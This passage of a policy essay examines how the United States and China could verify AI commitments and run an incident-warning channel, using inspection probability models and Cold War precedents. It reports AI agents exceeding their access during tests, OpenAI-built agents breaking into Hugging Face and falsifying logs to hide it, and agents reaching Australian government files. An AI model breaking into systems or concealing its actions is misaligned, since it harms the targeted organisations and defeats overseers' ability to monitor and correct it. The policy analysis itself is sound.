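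Their forecast for data centres is more credible because it rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites and that algorithms will improve quickly. Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but the two reports share an author, Miles Brundage, so their agreement is not fully independent. Nobody has yet tested a complete system against a government that was trying to beat it. The five-year estimate also depends on governments paying for the research and installation. If they waited until a crisis to begin, negotiators would have to rely mostly on interviews, intelligence and on-site visits.

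Publishing research on verification can help anyone trying to cheat, because it describes how inspectors work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges this risk but judges that the benefit of more detailed proposals outweighs it. That is probably right for now, because engineers can fix a flaw only after someone has pointed it out.

### Why many weak checks can fail

Inspectors do not need to be certain of catching a cheat on each visit. If each check has a chance q of detecting a violation, and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of n checks detects it is

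1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If ten independent checks each have only a 20% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Random sampling is a good way to make checks nearly independent. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 1 percent of them. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random and ask to see each one, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, even though they check only 0.03 percent of the chips.

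The formula fails when one trick defeats every check. Suppose there is an even chance that the cheat can fool the sensors completely, so that q is 0 if it can and 0.4 if it can't. The average is still 0.2, but the chance of detection after ten checks is only about 50 percent, and a thousand more checks would not raise it above that. This is why Baker and colleagues want several methods with different weaknesses. For example, an engineer could still report the cheating even if a software flaw defeated a power meter.

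Hidden sites are a simpler problem for the formula. If the forbidden run takes place in a building that inspectors don't know about, q is 0 for every visit to the declared buildings. Checking the register for missing chips won't reveal chips that were never registered, either. Frequent successful inspections could even do harm if they made a government more confident about places that nobody had inspected.

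More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check of an honest government has a 2 percent chance of wrongly suggesting a violation, ten checks have about an 18 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. A treaty that required a penalty for every alarm would soon collapse. Baker and colleagues recommend first requesting clarification and then conducting a focused investigation, with later steps including a temporary pause of the suspect cluster or a partial penalty. This sequence is sensible for a slow violation but may take too long if a training run will finish next week.

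### Who would inspect

American and Soviet officials inspected each other's missile sites, with escorts from the host country. For nuclear energy, governments rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors serve many countries. A third party could in principle report only whether a state was complying, which would remove the trade-off between transparency and security. But Coe and Vaynman note that both sides must trust the third party to be impartial and to keep spies out, and spies got into the inspection teams in Iraq.

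Harack proposes that computers do the inspecting. A human inspector remembers what he sees, but both governments can read a program in full and confirm that it keeps only the result. This argument is weaker for the hardware, because American companies design most of the leading chips and Chinese engineers might suspect a hidden flaw in any of them. American engineers would have the same suspicion of a Huawei chip. The two governments could take random machines apart to look for such flaws. They could also run the same check on both countries' chips and compare the results, which would make deception harder.

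For a first agreement, reciprocal inspection by the two governments looks more realistic than a new international agency. Each would know that it would have to accept at its own data centres whatever it demanded at the other's. The main difficulty is that companies own most of the sites, and an American cloud provider may worry as much about its American competitors as about China.

### What could anyone check about the Shenzhen promise?

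The promise on human involvement in military decisions, in any of Bessent's versions, is about the hardest kind of AI commitment to verify. Counting chips wouldn't help much, because the software that guides a drone can run on a small computer inside it. Baker and colleagues say that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Inspecting the software would involve a severe trade-off between transparency and security, because the inspector would see how a weapon picks its targets, which an enemy would like to know.

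Outsiders could still observe some things:

- whether each government publishes a rule and defines "major military operation";
- whether it issues orders and training manuals that put the rule into effect;
- whether commanders approve actions during exercises, if they invite foreign observers;
- whether a captured drone can choose and attack a target after losing contact with its operator.

None of these would show what happens in a command post during a war. According to volny.centrum.cz, recognising a military target and deciding to destroy it are different acts, and armies already use AI for the first. If a system recommends 200 targets in an hour and one officer approves them all, he has an average of 18 seconds for each. The records would show a human involved in every decision, though he may only have pressed a button. A military could also use a software update to switch a weapon from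 supervised to independent operation soon after the inspectors left.

Cryptographic fingerprints might be somewhat useful after an incident. Each military could keep a record of who approved an operation and when, and regularly give the other side a fingerprint of the record. If an attack later caused a dispute, the accused military could show the relevant entry and prove that nobody had written it after the attack. But the entry would not prove that the officer had thought about the decision, or even that a person had entered the approval. Militaries might also refuse to share fingerprints because the timing could reveal when they were active.

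How much verification matters depends on what a promise of human control requires. If a person must only make the decision to launch a large offensive, neither government is likely to want to break the promise. In Coe and Vaynman's model, little monitoring is needed when the temptation to cheat is weak, so the promise could hold without inspectors. If a person must approve every strike, a side that cheated could act faster, and each side would have good reason to fear that the other was cheating. This stricter version would restrain both militaries much more, but nobody knows how to verify it.

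The promise could make it harder for a government to attack a ship and then blame a computer, because it would be admitting that it had broken its word. That is useful if the excuse is false. But if a machine really did fire by mistake, the government would have a new reason to hide this, just when its rival most needed to know that nobody had ordered the attack.

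## Incident notification and reciprocal first steps

A government can promise to warn a rival about dangerous AI accidents without admitting inspectors or giving up any research. Washington and Beijing made roughly this promise in September 2026. Supporters of such agreements often hope that keeping small promises will build enough trust for larger ones.

The American psychologist Charles Osgood described a way for rival governments to build trust in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He thought arms races continued partly because each side waited for the other to move first, so he proposed that one government take a step on its own. It should announce the step in advance, invite a matching reply without insisting on one, and carry out the step on schedule whatever the rival says. The rival should be able to verify that the step was taken, and the step should be too small to endanger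 the government taking it. If the rival replies in kind, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the government should resist that particular act and then go back to making offers.

A matching reply is informative only if an untrustworthy government would be less likely to give it. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival would keep a larger agreement at 0.3. A trustworthy rival would match a small step with a probability of 0.8. A rival that planned to cheat later would match it with a probability of 0.4, because doing so is cheap. If the rival does match it, the government should raise its estimate to

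0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46

In the first section's example, the government needed p to be above 0.6 before it would accept a commitment. A second matched step with the same odds would raise p to about 0.63, which is just enough. But a cheat who expects the steps to lead to a commitment will match both on purpose, and then the government learns nothing from the replies. A single, more burdensome step, which a trustworthy rival would match with a probability of 0.6 and a cheat with only 0.1, would raise p to 0.72 if matched. The steps that rivals match most easily are therefore usually the least informative.

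### A withdrawal that Moscow matched and a pause that Washington didn't

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked Moscow to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads without negotiating a treaty, which would probably have taken years.

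Both governments had other reasons to want these weapons gone. Germany had reunified and Soviet troops were leaving eastern Europe, so short-range American missiles in Germany had lost most of their purpose. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, both governments feared that the Soviet Union would break up and leave warheads scattered across several new countries. Bush's announcement probably made it easier for Gorbachev to order the warheads collected. Neither side allowed inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised. The withdrawals never led to a treaty on tactical weapons.

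Gorbachev had tried a first step of his own in 1985, when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He offered to continue the pause if the United States joined it, and extended it several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The Reagan administration said it needed tests to develop new warheads and check old ones. It also said that the Soviet Union had finished a busy series of tests just before the pause, and that small Soviet tests might go undetected. American officials remembered that Moscow had ended an informal pause in 1961 with a large series of explosions. In the acceptance condition, Washington's C was high. A Soviet pause could raise p a little, but it did not make American restraint less burdensome.

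The pause still had some effect in the United States, where the House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest tests, though the measure did not become law. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another pause, which Russia continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1992 Congress imposed one on American tests. Gorbachev's offer was much the same as in 1985, but the Cold War had ended and the United States had little need for new warheads.

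These cases suggest that a first step works best when both governments are already willing to accept the restraint it requires. Most limits on AI development resemble limits on nuclear testing in 1985 more than limits on nuclear artillery shells in 1991, because both governments still expect to gain from the next model. They can more easily agree to warn each other about accidents, since neither country needs to hide every accident to compete.

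Trump and Xi have so far reciprocated courtesies more readily than restraint. Trump greeted Xi at the airfield in September. Xi met Trump at the airport in November, which he had never done for another leader, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Analysts told CNA that Beijing was prepared to answer further American restrictions with restrictions of its own, so reciprocity could easily make the chip dispute worse.

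### How an AI warning would reach the other government

The two governments have not published a design for their incident channel. Based on what specialists have proposed and how older channels work, a warning would probably go through four stages:

1. A developer discovers that its system has done something dangerous and reports it to its own government.
2. Officials decide whether the incident meets a threshold that both governments have agreed.
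3. A named office sends a notice to its counterpart abroad.
4. The counterpart confirms receipt, checks the networks in its own country and replies.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. He expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff, either at existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators.

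American reporting rules are patchy. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, though some cases in which a model deceives its developer also qualify. These reports can reach Beijing only if the federal government has a way to receive them and pass them on.

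The threshold for notification is also unsettled. In September the United States proposed a system for incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). In November Bessent spoke more broadly of "serious incidents", The Straits Times reported. Triolo suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

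### Testing the design on the incidents of 2026

In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. The incident would count under Triolo's trigger because the agents broke into an American company's computers. It might not count under Chan's because they did not shut down a hospital or anything similar. Whether it threatened national security is a matter of opinion, and each government would be tempted to decide that its own accidents did not.

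The timing of the Hugging Face case is more worrying for the channel's design. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI found only on the 20th that its own agents had probably been responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have spent a week investigating an attack from an American company's systems while Washington had nothing to report. The channel should therefore let victims ask whether an attack came from the other country's systems, as well as let the responsible side report one. A developer that was asked could search its records for the relevant days, which is much faster than waiting for a routine review to find the problem.

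In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that another OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia, which is not part of it. Accidents in other countries could still matter to China, because a model that escapes its controls in Australia could do the same in Shanghai.

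Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outside organisations' real systems during tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). The company disclosed the first three at the end of July, and Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. The Anthropic and Hugging Face cases both began in tests meant to make AI safer. If governments exempted testing accidents from the reporting rules, they would miss some of the most informative incidents.

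### Why a government might stay silent

A government that reports an accident reveals a weakness, but staying silent protects it only if the rival never finds out. Let d be the chance that the rival would discover the accident anyway. Reporting the accident means a loss of W, from the weakness it reveals. If the rival discovers an accident that the government hid, the government loses W and a further L in trust. Silence also brings an expected loss of h from the chance that the rival mistakes the accident for an attack. Reporting is better if

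h + dL > (1 − d)W

With the invented values h = 1, L = 3 and W = 6, a government should report an incident once d passes about 0.56. If an agent broke into the rival's own network, it would probably leave traces, so d might be 0.8 and the government would report it. If an agent escaped its controls but never left the laboratory, d might be 0.1 and the government would keep quiet. So governments will tend to report accidents that their rivals would have discovered anyway. These reports are still valuable when speed matters, but they leave out the near misses from which the other side could learn most.

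Officials can reduce W by limiting what a notice contains. The recipient needs to know which systems the agent reached and how to recognise and block it, but not how the developer trained the model or why its safeguards failed. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides incidents into accidents and deliberate attacks, but a government could send a false notice that reports its own attack as an accident. The recipient should therefore judge a notice partly by whether the sender then helps shut the agent down quickly. An honest government has good reason to help, whereas an attacker would want the agent to keep running.

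### Four older channels

Older channels between rivals show what happens after someone sends a warning.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Who handles messages | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | Any crisis that leaders think serious enough | Operators on duty day and night | Leaders used it in several crises, beginning with the 1967 Middle East war |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Dangerous behaviour by American and Soviet ships and aircraft | Naval officers | Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop |
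| Nuclear accident notification convention, 1986 | Accidents that may spread radiation across borders | Named national offices and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Japan reported the Fukushima accident in 2011, but no country admitted causing a radioactive cloud over Europe in 2017 |
| US–China crisis lines, from 1998 | Political and military crises | Leaders' offices and defence ministries | China has left American calls unanswered or declined them |

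Washington and Moscow set up the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages had taken hours to arrive. It carried typed text rather than speech, which gave leaders time to think and reduced mistakes in translation. Operators exchanged test messages every hour to find faults before an emergency. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the 1967 war, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. An AI channel would similarly need to explain alarming events before a rival could misread them.

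The Incidents at Sea Agreement forbade American and Soviet crews to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Each navy reported complaints through its attachés, and officers met every year to review them. The officers mostly kept wider political quarrels out of the meetings, which continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War. Soviet warships still broke the rules during the 1973 Middle East war by practising attacks on American aircraft carriers.

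Governments wrote the 1986 convention within months of the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. Moscow had announced the accident only after more than two days, on the day Swedish instruments detected the radiation. The convention requires a country to notify others promptly of an accident that could spread a significant amount of radiation across a border, and to name an office that others can contact at any hour. But the government of the country where the accident happens decides whether the amount is significant. In 2017 instruments across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material that French experts traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility.

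American attempts to reach Chinese officials in emergencies have gone worse. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The American ambassador spent hours trying to get someone in Beijing to take his call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the American defence secretary. Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times the Americans had used the hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room.

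The problem was probably how Beijing handles crises, not the equipment. Chinese officials may be unable to say anything until senior leaders agree on a position, which can take many hours. Beijing also refuses contact to show anger. Some Chinese analysts have argued that crisis lines make American surveillance near China's coast safer and therefore more likely to continue, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. Beijing could make the same argument about AI if it thought a warning channel helped American companies justify taking risks.

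The channels that worked gave particular people the job of replying and let them practise before a crisis. Their users could also answer without conceding anything in the larger dispute, so a Soviet admiral could discuss a near collision without accepting the American position on Berlin. It helped that both governments badly feared the same outcome, but a well-designed channel cannot create that shared fear.

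An AI channel could copy several of these features fairly easily. Technical staff could exchange test messages every day and be allowed to confirm receipt without asking a minister. The first notice could report what happened without accepting blame, leaving the explanation for later. Engineers from both countries could meet every year to review the notices and revise the threshold. Sisson thinks that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure, so the staff would also need a direct route to them.

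Because trade officials run the AI talks, the channel also needs protection from trade disputes. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of the talks at which Bessent proposed the channel. The two governments could preserve that separation by agreeing in writing not to suspend the channel over tariffs or chips.

### Amodei's sequence and the limits of the relationship

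Dario Amodei proposed a longer sequence of steps to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Roytburg, he wanted countries to start with a narrow agreement, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that build a global alert system.

Other reports of the speech describe the later steps differently. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* that he asked governments to work out how to verify what models can do and to set common standards for testing. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) gives a similar account and does not mention an alert system. The difference matters because checking what a model can do is much easier than checking whether a government is keeping its commitments.

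A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would be a sensible place to start because governments would give up little. Most have already promised, in the Biological Weapons Convention, not to develop such weapons by any method. For the same reason, the ban would change little unless it also required governments to make AI companies block such use. That requirement would demand more of governments, but it would probably be acceptable to the United States and China, since neither wants terrorists to have biological weapons.

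Verification is a much harder second step, and governments could wait years for an alert system if they had to complete verification first. An alert system does not depend on verification, because a warning about an intrusion is useful even if nobody can inspect the laboratory it came from. Washington and Beijing have in effect started with a two-country version of the last step in Roytburg's account, which seems the better order.

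Chris McGuire, a former official, thinks the September summit may have come close to the limit of what the relationship allows, and American policy supports his view. Stan reported that Kratsios wrote after the summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios would consider it a failure if a small commitment grew into a larger one and ended in international control. An economist told CNA that Trump also has less freedom to bargain since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

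The testing exchange and military understanding that Bessent described in November are weak evidence against McGuire's view, because both would go further than September's terms. But the two governments have not published a joint text containing either.

Specialists who expect little progress still see a use for small steps. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks of AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested in Ng's article that the two countries build trust by starting with farm trade, which he considered an easy subject, and gave AI as an example of a harder one.

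The Cold War is weaker evidence than it appears that small agreements build trust for larger ones. The hotline agreement came less than seven weeks before the partial test ban treaty of 1963, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement one day before the ABM Treaty. A small agreement cannot have built much of the trust behind a large one signed the next day. The same political changes probably produced both. Leaders who had decided to improve relations could sign several agreements at once, and the small ones were easier to finish.

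### When a channel replaces harder promises

Critics could object that an incident channel makes larger commitments less likely because it gives leaders political cover, as the EU's human rights dialogue with China does. A channel is especially convenient for leaders because it doesn't restrict anyone's research. It also deals with accidents after they happen, so it would do little to stop a model from helping someone secretly make a biological weapon.

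The objection is strongest if a harder commitment is available. None seems to have been available in September 2026, since Trump had publicly rejected controls and China had not offered a specific limit. Refusing the channel would then have left both countries without warnings and no closer to a limit on training. Unlike a dialogue that only produces more meetings, a channel is also worthwhile if it stops one government from retaliating against an accident, even if it never leads to anything else.

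The danger that the channel will replace stricter commitments will grow if those commitments become possible, for example after a serious accident. A clear sign would be an official citing the channel as a reason to reject mandatory testing or limits on training. Campaigners and legislators could reduce this danger by asking now for dated follow-up steps. Following Osgood's advice, Washington could announce that for six months it will tell Beijing whenever it learns that an American AI agent has entered a Chinese network, and invite China to do the same. It could then publish the number of notices sent and received, without details. Neither government would have to slow its research, but this step would be harder to fake than an agreement to meet again.
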